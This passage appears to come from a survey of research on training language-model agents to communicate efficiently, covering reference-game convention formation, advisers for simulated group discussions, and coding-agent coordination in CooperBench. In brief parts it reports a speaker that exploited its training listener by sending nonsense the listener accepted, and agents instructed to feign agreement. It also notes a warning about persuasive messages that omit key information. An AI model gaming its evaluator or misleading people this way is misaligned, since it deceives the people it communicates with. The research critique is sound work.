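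In the repeated version, each picture is the target several times, and both players learn after every guess whether it was right. Human pairs usually need fewer words as they go on. By the end, a phrase such as "the ice skater" may be enough, because both players remember which picture it means. This kind of temporary agreement is called a convention. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of students describe ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. Over five rounds, the descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6 while accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports similar shortening among 151 pairs.

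Pairs of GPT-5 agents with no extra training also became accurate in Jones and colleagues' game, rising from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions only shortened from 58 words to 56. Their final accuracy could hardly improve, so training could mainly help them say the same thing in fewer words.

### Pairs built from a listener's guesses

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker on preference pairs from simulated games. The speaker and listener both start from the pretrained version of Gemma-3-12B, without instruction tuning. The researchers first fine-tuned the listener to match photographs with human-written captions, then kept it fixed while the speaker learned.

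In each game, the two models see four photographs, often similar ones, and play 20 turns, with each photograph as the target five times. At every turn, the speaker writes four descriptions of the target, and the listener makes a guess from each. The shortest description that produced a correct guess is the winner, and any of the other three that was longer or produced a wrong guess is a loser. One of the four, chosen at random, is then added to the history that both models see on the next turn.

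The 500 photograph games contain 10,000 turns, which could yield up to 30,000 pairs, compared with the 16 stored pairs in Liu and colleagues' experiments. As in Optima, which also rewards brevity, both texts in a pair come from the same model at the same point in the same task. But here the listener responds to each message immediately rather than after a longer conversation.

The speaker then trains on the pairs with IPO, the relative of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two log-ratios:

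$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Vaduguru and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3, which makes the target difference between the log-ratios about 1.67. The target odds of the preferred description over the rejected one are therefore about 5.3 times those in the base model. This target is the same whether the rejected description misled the listener or was one word too long. The listener does not appear in the loss, but its guesses help determine which description is preferred.

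This rule can favour a message that often fails. Suppose three of the four descriptions are long and always work, and the fourth is "the brown dog", which fits two of the photographs, so the listener guesses correctly half the time. The short description beats all three long ones when the guess is right, and loses only to the shortest of those three when it is wrong. On average, it wins 1.5 pairs per turn and loses 0.5.

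The same phrase may be clear later in the game, once the players have used it for one photograph. The speaker is given the history, so it can learn to be detailed early in the game and brief later. The rule does not compare a message with earlier rounds, so any shortening during a game has to come from how the speaker uses the history.

### Results with human listeners

Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained speaker with people, using new images. On photographs, its messages became 41% shorter during a game, and listeners' success rose by 16% (15% in the paper's abstract). On tangrams, for which the researchers trained a separate speaker, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. These figures are changes within the trained speakers' games, not gains over the base model.

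The comparison with untrained models is less direct for photographs than for tangrams. Each listener played one game with the trained speaker and one with another model. For photographs, the untrained model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B, not the version that training started from. It did not shorten its messages, and it kept introducing new words for the same picture. For tangrams, the untrained model was the speaker's starting model, after the researchers had adapted its vision component to tangrams. By the last round, listeners responded faster to the trained speaker in both comparisons, partly because short messages take less time to read, so response times are not independent evidence of better understanding. In questionnaires, listeners preferred the trained tangram speaker to its starting model but had no clear preference between the photograph speakers.

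Some of the human speakers in the study were inefficient. Nine of the 30 who described photographs, and six of the 12 who described tangrams, kept changing their wording instead of settling on a convention.

### Training on success alone or brevity alone

Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers with two other rules for choosing winners. The success-only rule prefers a description the listener understood over one it misunderstood. The cost-only rule prefers the shorter of two descriptions, whether or not the listener guessed correctly.

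The cost-only speaker wrote short messages that conveyed almost nothing. With GPT-5-mini as the listener on photographs, accuracy fell to near chance. The model, the loss and the method of simulating games were the same as before, so the failure came from how the preferred messages were chosen. Training that rewards only a surface feature can therefore make a speaker useless to its partner, even when rewarding that feature together with success works well.

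The success-only speaker was more accurate with human listeners than the speaker trained on both criteria. However, its messages were much longer, and their length grew by 7% during the game because it reused its earlier wording without dropping the parts that were no longer necessary. It is the better partner if only correct choices matter, but the speaker trained on both criteria is preferable when the effort of reading and writing also matters.

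The same contrast appeared when the speaker was trained from Pixtral-12B and the listener was GPT-5-mini, though the effect on length was smaller. Training on both criteria shortened messages by 13.4%, from an average of 8.95 words to 7.74.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, also found that rewarding success through reinforcement learning made messages longer. They trained speakers based on Molmo-7B-D to describe an object within a single image, using two listener models. One was an ordinary Molmo model that pointed to an object based on the description. The other predicted where a person's eyes would move after each word, which let the researchers reward individual words for bringing the predicted gaze closer to the target. The table gives results with human listeners, who heard each description and clicked on an object.

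| Speaker and what its training rewarded | Correct (%) | Words | Seconds to find target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.22 |
| Ordinary listener's final choice | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.79 |
| Predicted gaze reaching the target at any point | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.04 |
| Each word that moved the predicted gaze closer | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.13 |
| Each word that moved the ordinary listener's guess closer | 73.9 | 4.4 | 4.97 |
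| Words up to the ordinary listener's first correct guess | 66.8 | 2.0 | 3.98 |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.87 |

The abstract presents 80.0% accuracy and a length of 4.0 words together, but these figures come from two different speakers. The speaker that used four words was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained one. Word-by-word rewards therefore saved listeners time but barely improved their accuracy. Human descriptions were shorter and more accurate than those of every trained speaker in the table except one, whose two-word descriptions were even shorter but much less accurate.

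### Learning when to be brief from television scripts

A speaker can also learn conventions from human dialogue, with no listener involved in the training. For *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took preference pairs from 2,000 television scripts. They used software to find things that characters mention again later with a shorter phrase. In one script, "the Seattle Christmas parade" becomes "the parade".

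In 11,106 pairs, the preferred message uses the short phrase at the later mention, and the rejected message repeats the long one. Another 10,135 pairs concern the first mention, where the long phrase is preferred. A model cannot fit both sets by always being brief, as the cost-only speaker was, because the better length depends on what the conversation has already established.

The training starts from Gemma-2-9b-instruct and Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, two models already tuned to follow instructions. A short stage of SFT first teaches them to write a special marker before anything they mention again. Further preference pairs reinforce the correct use of this marker. The preference stage uses a variant of DPO called APO-zero:

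$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero has a separate term for each text in a pair, so it keeps raising the preferred text's probability. Hua and colleagues chose it because their paired texts often differ by only one noun phrase, and DPO is especially prone to lowering the preferred text's probability when the two are that similar.

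The models were tested on a reference game that was absent from training and used words instead of pictures. A set might contain a dustpan, a cleaning bucket, a kitchen broom and a laundry basket, and the speaker was not allowed to use any of those words. It could describe the dustpan as "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". Each item was the target six times, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the listener.

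Trained Gemma shortened its messages from 42.1 characters in the first round to 31.0 in the last, and trained Llama from 48.4 to 41.6. The base models often made their messages longer and introduced new words for items they had already described. The trained models' wording became more consistent, though people still did better and ended with messages of 17.3 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5% of games in which the speakers' wording kept changing. Hua and colleagues think many of these participants had misunderstood the instructions.

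Training again improved efficiency, this time on an unfamiliar task, but it did not lead to more correct guesses. The trained speakers were slightly less accurate than the base models in the first round and improved to about the same level by the last.

Preference training alone did not achieve this. Without the SFT stage and the marker, Gemma's messages became longer during the game and Llama's wording was less consistent. Accuracy fell by as much as 8% for Gemma. SFT alone, without the marker, made the models repeat their first description almost word for word. The transfer to a new game therefore depended on the whole procedure, not just the preference pairs.

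The second test was closer to the training data. The models completed 481 replies to people asking about official documents, and GPT-4o judged which reply referred to earlier topics more concisely. Trained Gemma won 121 comparisons with its base model and lost 45, and trained Llama won 135 and lost 46. Most of the rest were ties. No reader had to act on the replies, so this test measures only their form. On this test, preference training alone did about as well as the full procedure. Gemma matched or beat the human reply in 80.5% of decided cases after preference training alone, compared with 79.1% after the full procedure.

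Prompting can produce the same behaviour in the game, but only with very specific instructions. Base models became brief and consistent when Hua and colleagues told them to keep the important words from earlier messages, add no new ones, and stop once they could not shorten a message further. General advice to save words had little effect. The researchers reject the detailed prompt because it would not apply outside reference games. For the document replies, they tried a more general prompt with worked examples. With it, Gemma matched or beat the human reply in 73.9% of cases, up from 71.9%, compared with 79.1% for the trained model.

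### Whether a different listener understands

The speaker in Vaduguru and colleagues' study learned from the guesses of one listener model, but people and GPT-5-mini also understood its messages. It probably helped that the speaker started as a model that already wrote ordinary English, that the IPO loss limited how far it could move from that model, and that the listener had learned from human-written captions. Training with one listener can fail badly without these choices.

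In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) used small neural networks that were not pretrained language models. They trained a speaker to describe coloured shapes solely by getting a fixed listener to choose the correct image from three. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, the speaker reached 94% accuracy on new games with its training listener, but only 36% with a separately trained listener, about what guessing would give. Only 1% of its tokens came from the game's normal vocabulary of colours and shapes. The training listener responded confidently to nonsense, and the speaker learned to exploit this. With a vocabulary of 15 suitable words, the same method gave 90% accuracy with the training listener and 80% with the new one.

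Training with several listeners reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues averaged the judgements of up to 30 separately trained listeners, which tended to disagree about meaningless messages. The gap between results with familiar and new listeners narrowed as the group grew. When both sides learn together, the listener may be the main source of the problem. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that restraining the listener's learning improved results on new examples, while restraining the speaker's did not help as much.

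Wright and Suhr's results show a milder version of the same failure. Their two-word speaker beat the untrained model on a combined measure of accuracy and brevity when the listener was another machine, but did worse than the untrained model when the listeners were people. A test with a second model can therefore miss problems that human partners would have.

Human partners can also struggle with a model that communicates well with a copy of itself. When people and GPT-5 took turns as speaker in Jones and colleagues' game, accuracy started at 54% and reached only about 70% in the last round. GPT-5 tended to describe shapes and angles, while people preferred comparisons. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons as people do, message length matched that of human pairs, and accuracy improved but stayed well below that of human pairs. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker did well with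 people, but it never had to understand their descriptions, which a full teammate would need to do.

A speaker can use consistent wording without having adapted to its partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones that combined turns from two different pairs describing the same target. Among untrained GPT-5 agents, about 98% of turns contained shared vocabulary in both real and artificial pairs, so their agreement did not depend on having played together. Humans shared far more wording in real pairs than in artificial ones. Neither convention-formation study made this comparison. Showing the late, short messages to a listener who had missed the earlier rounds would test whether the messages rely on a shared history or are just good short descriptions.

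### From choosing a picture to finishing a task

Messages in the game are easy to label because the speaker knows the right answer and the listener has only a few options. In the delivery example, neither agent knows the right day at first, but B's booking soon shows whether A's message worked. A training system could score that message almost as directly as a description of a picture. It could not score a warning about a code change as directly if the warning matters only hours later, after several other agents have replied and made their own changes.

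A longer task also gives the speaker fewer chances to correct itself. In these games, the speaker learns after every turn whether the listener understood, but an agent that hears nothing until the project ends may keep using a short name that its partner misread the first time. When there is more than one reader, a teammate who joined later may not understand a name that another teammate does.

Success in the game also depends only on whether the listener picks the right item. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to communicate efficiently might persuade someone to buy a product in few words by leaving out important information. The purchase would count as a success, even though a fuller message could have led to a better decision.

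## Experiments with a trained adviser whose group may reinterpret its advice

In a reference game, the listener's choice immediately shows whether a description worked. The effect of advice on a group is harder to judge, because members may misread the advice, argue about it, or acknowledge it without acting on it. Nath and colleagues, whose theorem about DPO concerns this kind of reinterpretation, tested trained advisers in simulated discussions. The adviser ran on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, and GPT-4o played the group members.

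### A card puzzle and a set of blocks

The card puzzle is the one described earlier, in which the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. With the cards U, S, 8 and 9, the group should turn over U and 9, because only an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule. The simulated discussions start from real ones in DeliData, a collection of 500 conversations among groups of two to six people.

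A group solves the puzzle if it turns over the vowel and the odd number and leaves the even number and the consonant. A finer score gives a quarter of a point for each of these four decisions the group gets right, so a group whose only mistake is turning over one unnecessary card fails the puzzle but scores 0.75.

In the block task, three people work out the weights of five coloured blocks, knowing only that the red one weighs 10 grams. The blue block also weighs 10 grams, the green 20, the purple 30 and the yellow 50. People in the original study had a balance scale, but the simulated members have only the conversation and cannot weigh the blocks to check a claim. GPT-4o lists the propositions that all members have accepted, such as "purple is heavier than green", and the researchers compare the list with the true weights.

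In both tasks, the adviser interrupts when members hold conflicting or mistaken beliefs and asks them to think again, which Nath and colleagues call friction. It is not supposed to give the answer.

### How GPT-4o rated the advice

To produce training pairs, Nath and colleagues first had GPT-4o play both the adviser and the group, for 15 turns per discussion. At each turn, the adviser described the group's disagreement or mistaken belief and wrote several candidate messages. GPT-4o then scored the messages from 1 to 10 to select a winner and a loser, and the discussion continued from the winner.

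As in Optima, both messages in a pair come from the same model at the same point in a task. The score is only GPT-4o's rating after a single exchange, whereas Optima continued the discussion from each candidate to see which one led to the right answer. GPT-4o also wrote every preferred message, so the smaller Llama model was trained on a stronger model's advice.

A human check of the labels gave agreement scores of 0.92 and 0.58, where 1 would be complete agreement. The lower score leaves room for substantial disagreement. Even the higher one measures agreement about how good the advice seems, not whether the group went on to solve the task.

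In one example from the paper, the adviser's message received 10 out of 10 but did not change the group's wrong answer. The cards were 3, U, 8 and V, so the right choice was U and 3. Before the adviser intervened, the group had already settled on 3, U and 8, and one member had told the others to submit those cards. The adviser's notes wrongly described the group as considering only U and 8, and its message asked whether odd numbers also mattered. The members all agreed that they should check the 3, and they kept the same three cards. Nath and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case of advice that moved the group from an incomplete answer to a sounder one.

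### Six ways to train the adviser

All six advisers start from the same Llama model and learn from GPT-4o's discussions:

- **SFT** trains the model to reproduce the winning messages one at a time.
- **Imitation** also trains it to reproduce winning messages, but with the whole discussion up to that point as context.
- **DPO** and **IPO** start from the SFT model and train on the pairs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.
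- **PPO** uses scores from a small reward model trained on the pairs.
- **FAAF**, short for frictional agent alignment framework, is the researchers' own method. It comes from an earlier paper led by Nath, *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025), which had language models judge the advice without running a discussion.

FAAF changes the IPO loss. The adviser describes the disagreement before it writes its message, and FAAF compares the winner and the loser both with that description in the prompt and without it:

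$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2\beta} - \big[\Delta_{\text{with}} + \Delta_{\text{without}}\big]\Big)^2$$

Each $\Delta$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5. IPO uses only $\Delta_{\text{with}}$, which has to reach 5 by itself. FAAF also meets the target if $\Delta_{\text{with}}$ is 3 and $\Delta_{\text{without}}$ is 2.

Nath and colleagues argue that the second term teaches the adviser to recognise disagreements as well as respond to them. Their proof treats the message's probability without a description of the disagreement as an average over all the descriptions the adviser might have written. In training, though, they appear to leave the description out of the prompt, and a language model's probability for the message given that shorter prompt need not equal the average. FAAF may instead help because the adviser learns to write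 good advice even when its description is poor.

Neither term in FAAF's loss refers to the partner. The objection to DPO in the theorem is that its loss contains nothing about how the group transforms the advice. That objection applies to FAAF too, so it cannot explain why FAAF does better.

### Results on the card puzzle

The study has two versions with different results. The earlier one, *Let's Roleplay*, tested each adviser in 100 card discussions of 15 turns. The later one used 50 discussions of 10 turns per condition. Both also included resisting groups, whose members were told to acknowledge the advice but not follow it. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved for three of the advisers.

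| Adviser's training | Earlier version, ordinary groups | Earlier version, resisting groups | Later version, ordinary groups | Later version, resisting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29 | 18 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| DPO | 48 | 27 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| FAAF | 60 | 45 | 48.5 | 52.6 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which is some evidence that preference training adds something to SFT. The individual differences in the later version are uncertain. If each discussion counts once, a success rate near 45% over 50 discussions has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. DPO's lead over SFT in ordinary groups is 6.3 points, or about three discussions. FAAF's lead over DPO is 6.7 points in ordinary groups and 9.8 in resisting ones. Only FAAF's 24.3-point lead over SFT in resisting groups is clearly larger than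 chance would usually produce.

Imitation did better than DPO without using any losing examples. With the imitation-trained adviser, resisting groups solved 47.4% of puzzles in the later version. In the earlier version, ordinary groups solved 54% and resisting groups solved 37%. Similarly, SFT on the best conversations provided most of the improvement in Optima. However, imitation allowed up to 6,096 tokens of discussion and advice, while DPO and IPO limited the prompt to 2,048 tokens, so long discussions may have contributed less to DPO and IPO training.

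The comparison between FAAF and DPO is also harder to interpret because Nath and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens for IPO and FAAF but do not report doing so for DPO. The single-agent experiments on length showed that the standard DPO loss gives longer texts more influence. The paper reports only average message lengths across all the advisers, so it is unclear whether the DPO adviser wrote longer messages or whether that affected its groups.

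The earlier version gives better evidence about FAAF's two terms. With ordinary groups, an adviser trained with IPO, which uses only the first term, solved 44% of the puzzles. An adviser trained on only the second term solved 39%, and one trained on both solved 60%. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 16-point gain over IPO is unlikely to be pure chance.

The ratings also had some value as labels, despite the example with U, 8 and 3. In the earlier version, a reward model trained on the same pairs compared each adviser's messages with the SFT adviser's. On the card puzzle, it preferred FAAF's messages in 88% of cases, imitation's in 83%, IPO's in 77%, DPO's in 73% and PPO's in 68%. The advisers' groups rank in the same order by success on the puzzle, except that DPO and IPO swap places. GPT-4o's ratings therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to an adviser's average quality,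 even if they are little help in judging a particular message.

### Whether resistance harms a DPO adviser

Nath and colleagues conclude that DPO and IPO advisers perform worse once partners modify their advice, as their theorem predicts. The later card results do not support this for DPO, whose success rate was 41.8% with ordinary groups and 42.8% with resisting ones. The resisting groups made more mistakes on individual cards, which lowered DPO's finer score to 79.4%, but they did not solve fewer puzzles. A test with 50 discussions could easily miss a real fall of ten points.

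In the earlier version, the DPO adviser's success rate fell from 48% to 27%, a drop of more than three standard errors. FAAF's rate also fell, by 15 points, and IPO's fell by 13, while PPO's stayed at 36%. FAAF lost less than DPO but more than IPO, which is supposed to have the same weakness as DPO.

The two versions simulated the group differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. In the earlier one, GPT-4o wrote all the members' replies together. In the later one, it played one member at a time, and resisting members received conflicting instructions. The first was to pretend to accept the advice while keeping to their original reasoning, and the second was to consider the adviser's suggestions critically and use them if relevant. Ordinary members also received the second instruction.

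At the final turn, when each member submits its cards, the researchers remove the instruction to resist. A member can therefore spend nine turns pretending to agree and then follow the advice in the answer that determines success. Members evidently followed some of the advice, because success rates in the later version ranged from 28.3% to 52.6% across advisers, and they would hardly have varied if members had disregarded the advice throughout.

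This condition tests the case where partners hide their disagreement, which can happen in a team. It is less informative about the more ordinary reinterpretation in the theorem, where a partner tries to follow a message but misunderstands it.

### Groups that agree on wrong answers

On the block task, the researchers measured how many propositions a group had agreed on by the end and what percentage were wrong, averaged over the turns of the discussion. The table gives both for the later version.

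| Adviser's training | Propositions agreed, ordinary groups | Wrong (%) | Propositions agreed, resisting groups | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.7 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| FAAF | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

Ordinary groups with the DPO adviser agreed on more propositions, but applying the error rates to the totals gives about 4.8 correct propositions for each adviser, so nearly all the additional agreement was on false propositions. This calculation is rough because the error rate covers the whole discussion and the total covers only its end.

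Agreement of this kind can make a team worse. If three members disagree about whether the yellow block weighs 40 or 50 grams, they have a reason to keep looking. If they all wrongly accept 40, they may stop, and any later calculation that uses the block's weight will be wrong too. A developer who labelled discussions by how quickly or widely the members agreed would rate the discussion that settled on 40 higher, and DPO would make the messages that led to that agreement more likely.

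Counting propositions can also make a group that keeps restating what it knows appear to share more knowledge than a group that states each fact once. The researchers count "green weighs 20 grams" and "green does not weigh 30 grams" as two items, although the first implies the second.

The results for resisting groups show another weakness of the measure. FAAF groups agreed on 8.3 propositions when told to resist advice and 5.1 otherwise. Nath and colleagues find this somewhat surprising and suggest that members clarified their beliefs by repeatedly rephrasing the adviser's claims. A simpler explanation is that these members were told to sound as though they accepted the advice. GPT-4o counts a proposition when every member states it or clearly agrees with it, and it cannot distinguish pretended agreement from real agreement, so some of the additional common ground may be pretended.

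The DPO groups' error rate also fell by half when they resisted, while the number of agreements barely changed. Perhaps members who kept to their own reasoning adopted fewer of the adviser's mistakes. If resistance were the main danger for a DPO adviser, we would expect the error rate to rise.

Neither the error rate nor the number of propositions agreed on is enough by itself to judge an adviser. With resisting groups, IPO had the lowest error rate of the preference-trained advisers, at 6.2%, but its groups agreed on only 4.2 propositions, and a group can keep its error rate low by agreeing on very little. PPO groups agreed on 5.2 propositions, but 13.4% of those were wrong.

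One of the paper's formulas for the standard error on this task divides by the square root of the number of turns, as if each turn were an independent trial. But turns in the same discussion build on each other, so with ten turns per discussion, the formula could give a standard error about a third of its proper size.

Counting how often members change their minds has the same problem as counting agreements. With resisting card groups, the rate was 32.9% for FAAF and about 27% for DPO and IPO. Nath and colleagues interpret the lower rates as premature agreement, but they could equally mean that members were right early and had no reason to change. In ordinary groups, PPO produced the most changes of mind, but many were to a wrong answer.

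### The comparison with an untrained adviser

The later version tests no untrained adviser in either task, so it can rank the six training methods but cannot show that any of them improves on the base model. The closest comparison, between DPO and the SFT model it started from, isolates what the preference pairs added. But SFT may itself have made the adviser worse than the original Llama model, as it did for the debating agents on Phi-3, and some of DPO's gain over SFT could then be recovery of what SFT lost.

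The earlier version tested Llama without the training, but it reports only how much Llama's groups agreed, not whether they found the right answer. Some of these tests also put the untrained model at a disadvantage. The researchers had it write a message at each turn of a discussion led by a trained adviser, then fed those stored messages into a new discussion. By the fifth turn, the new group might be talking about the purple block while the stored message responded to a remark about the green one. The researchers also ran the untrained model in its own discussions, which is a fairer test.

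Groups with trained advisers agreed on more propositions in almost every comparison. In the one exception, untrained Llama wrote messages while reading FAAF's block discussions, and new groups that received those messages agreed on more propositions than groups advised by DPO, IPO, PPO or the other trained baselines. Nath and colleagues take this as a sign of FAAF's value. The FAAF groups may also have already worked out much themselves, with the untrained model passing their conclusions on to the new groups.

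A group with no adviser would be another useful comparison. The researchers measure how much groups improve on their members' first answers, but people often solve this puzzle better after talking to each other, and a simulated group might too. Without that comparison, the researchers can't separate the benefit of the advice from the benefit of discussion.

### Training the members instead of the adviser

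In a follow-up, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) kept GPT-4o as the adviser and trained the members who receive its advice, again using Llama 3 8B Instruct. The training data came from discussions in which GPT-4o played both the adviser and the members. For DPO and IPO, a language-model judge chose between GPT-4o's responses.

The paper's own method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), aims to make members follow useful advice and ignore bad advice. Suppose the cards are U, S, 8 and 9, a member plans to turn over only U, and the adviser suggests adding 8. A member that simply agrees adds a useless card. A better member rejects the suggestion and works out that it needs the 9 as well as the U.

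ICR uses PPO with an additional penalty. After a member responds to advice, ICR computes how likely the same response would have been if the prompt had said that the advice could not help. The penalty grows with the difference between the two probabilities. The member therefore learns to prefer answers it would also give without trusting the adviser.

The table gives results from 100 discussions per task, each 15 turns long. The card score is the finer-grained one, from 0 to 1. The block score is the number of propositions agreed on, multiplied by the share of them that are correct. In the tests without dialogue, members could only mark their position on each card or state beliefs about the blocks in symbols, but the adviser still took part.

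| Members' training | Cards, with dialogue | Cards, without dialogue | Blocks, with dialogue | Blocks, without dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.71 | 0.68 | 5.97 | 6.04 |
| DPO | 0.82 | 0.79 | 9.56 | 7.60 |
| IPO | 0.78 | 0.75 | 7.64 | 6.80 |
| PPO | 0.81 | 0.78 | 7.37 | 7.81 |
| ICR | 0.88 | 0.85 | 14.06 | 10.87 |

DPO beat imitation in all four columns, the reverse of the result for advisers. On the cards, its lead was 0.11 both with and without dialogue, so the lead did not come from writing better messages to other members. The members probably became better at the puzzle or at judging the adviser's suggestions. On the blocks, DPO's lead was more than twice as large with dialogue, so better messages may have contributed there. The comparison again has no untrained members, so it ranks the methods but doesn't measure their gain over the base model.

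ICR's penalty is risky because a member could avoid it completely by ignoring all advice. In a test on the cards without dialogue, a moderate penalty of 0.2 worked best. A penalty of 0.01 was too weak to help members separate good advice from bad, and a penalty of 1.0 made them too reluctant to use advice at all. Nath and Krishnaswamy prove a bound that appears to favour an ever larger penalty, but the bound also includes a term for the members' task performance, which can get worse as the penalty grows.

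The researchers deliberately left agreement out of the training reward. In preliminary experiments, rewarding consensus was counterproductive and often made the members' conclusions less accurate. Those experiments are more direct evidence than the block results for advisers, because their training rewarded agreement itself.

Neither study tested its trained agents with people, though both versions of the adviser study name such a test as the next step. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' training messages, rated them, played their partners in the tests and extracted the propositions those partners agreed on, so an adviser could succeed by suiting GPT-4o in particular. People might also start to ignore an adviser that interrupts at every turn, whereas a simulated group will answer it. In the original DeliData conversations, people made only about 3.5 probing remarks of this kind per group, or roughly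 one in every ten utterances.

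## What the message logs of successful and failed teams show

Preference training on successful teams' messages can teach an agent only how those messages differ from others. Logs from teams without this training therefore indicate what a model would learn to copy. These logs are most informative when researchers also ran the same teams without messages, because the comparison shows whether the messages helped.

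### Messages that prevented conflicts but not failures

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent adds a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the partner's next prompt. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote joint solutions that pass every test. However, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

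The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the merged code passed both sets of tests. An ordinary merge fails when the agents' edits clash. The repaired merge first tries keeping both agents' lines where they clash, then calls a small model trained to fix trivial conflicts. The first column is for a single agent that implemented both features.

| Model | One agent | Pair, ordinary merge, no messages | Pair, ordinary merge, messages | Pair, repaired merge, no messages | Pair, repaired merge, messages |
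|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

After repairs, pairs passed 17.6% of tasks on average without messages and 17.1% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

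Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. With an ordinary merge, the pass rate for GPT-5 pairs was 6.5 percentage points higher when they could message each other. The repair steps removed that advantage by fixing many of the conflicts left by pairs that couldn't. The conclusion that messages did not raise success therefore depends partly on how the researchers merged the code. Teaching agents to avoid conflicting edits could still be worthwhile for developers whose merge tools don't make such repairs.

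Two edits can merge cleanly and still contradict each other. In one task, two agents extended the same function in the Jinja2 template library. One had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping, off by default, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on who would edit which part of lines 1161–1230. In a status message, one agent listed case sensitivity as on by default. Neither agent corrected the error, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that one sentence confirming the default would have prevented this.

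They also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other behaved as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication itself failed, such as when nobody answered a question. Training that improved only how agents write messages would have addressed about a quarter of these failures.

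### What a model would copy from the better runs

Khatua and colleagues also compared the conversations in successful and failed runs, where success appears to mean avoiding merge conflicts rather than passing the tests. Runs without conflicts contained an average of 32.6 mentions of line numbers, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts, and 13.1 mentions of file paths, compared with 10.0. They also had about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts. When a conversation opened with a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% when it did not.

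These habits could well prevent conflicts. If one agent writes that it is changing lines 40 to 62, its partner can avoid them, and a plan in the first message arrives before the partner has started editing. Some experimental evidence supports this. Overlapping edits became less common when the researchers changed the agents' prompt to require exact line numbers.

The same habits could also be by-products of ability. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 communicated more than the other models and were better programmers, so their runs might contain more line numbers even if no partner read them. An agent also has to find the right code before it can cite its location. Runs that opened with a plan had significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight levels of task difficulty, so easy tasks are an unlikely explanation, but differences between models could still be one.

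The comparison is also harder to interpret because every agent's prompt included instructions to share its approach early and to give exact file paths and line numbers. An agent that follows these instructions closely will probably follow its other instructions closely too, and produce better code for that reason. The figures are also totals for each run, so a longer conversation will usually contain more line numbers even if its messages are no more precise.

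Preference pairs cannot tell these explanations apart. Suppose a developer pairs runs that had no conflict with runs that did, and looks only at pairs in which one run opened with a plan and the other did not. The conflict rates above imply that the plan is in the preferred run in

$$\frac{0.706 \times 0.515}{0.706 \times 0.515 + 0.485 \times 0.294} \approx 72\%$$

of those pairs. In the worked example of polished messages, polish had no effect at all and was still in the preferred run in 74% of such pairs. DPO would reinforce planning about as strongly whether it prevents conflicts or only accompanies able agents. A developer could find out which by choosing at random which agents have to open with a plan.

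Asking fewer questions is the riskiest of these habits to copy. Khatua and colleagues regard questions as a symptom of trouble, because agents ask more when they are already in difficulty. An agent trained to ask fewer questions would still get into difficulty but would be less likely to get an answer.

Khatua and colleagues are more hopeful about some rare behaviour in successful runs, which they expect training on successful cooperation to reinforce. Agents sometimes confirmed to each other who would do what, or offered the partner a choice between two fully specified plans. Training might reinforce this behaviour, but few training pairs will contain it, while nearly all will contain line numbers and status reports.

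### Stronger models write more

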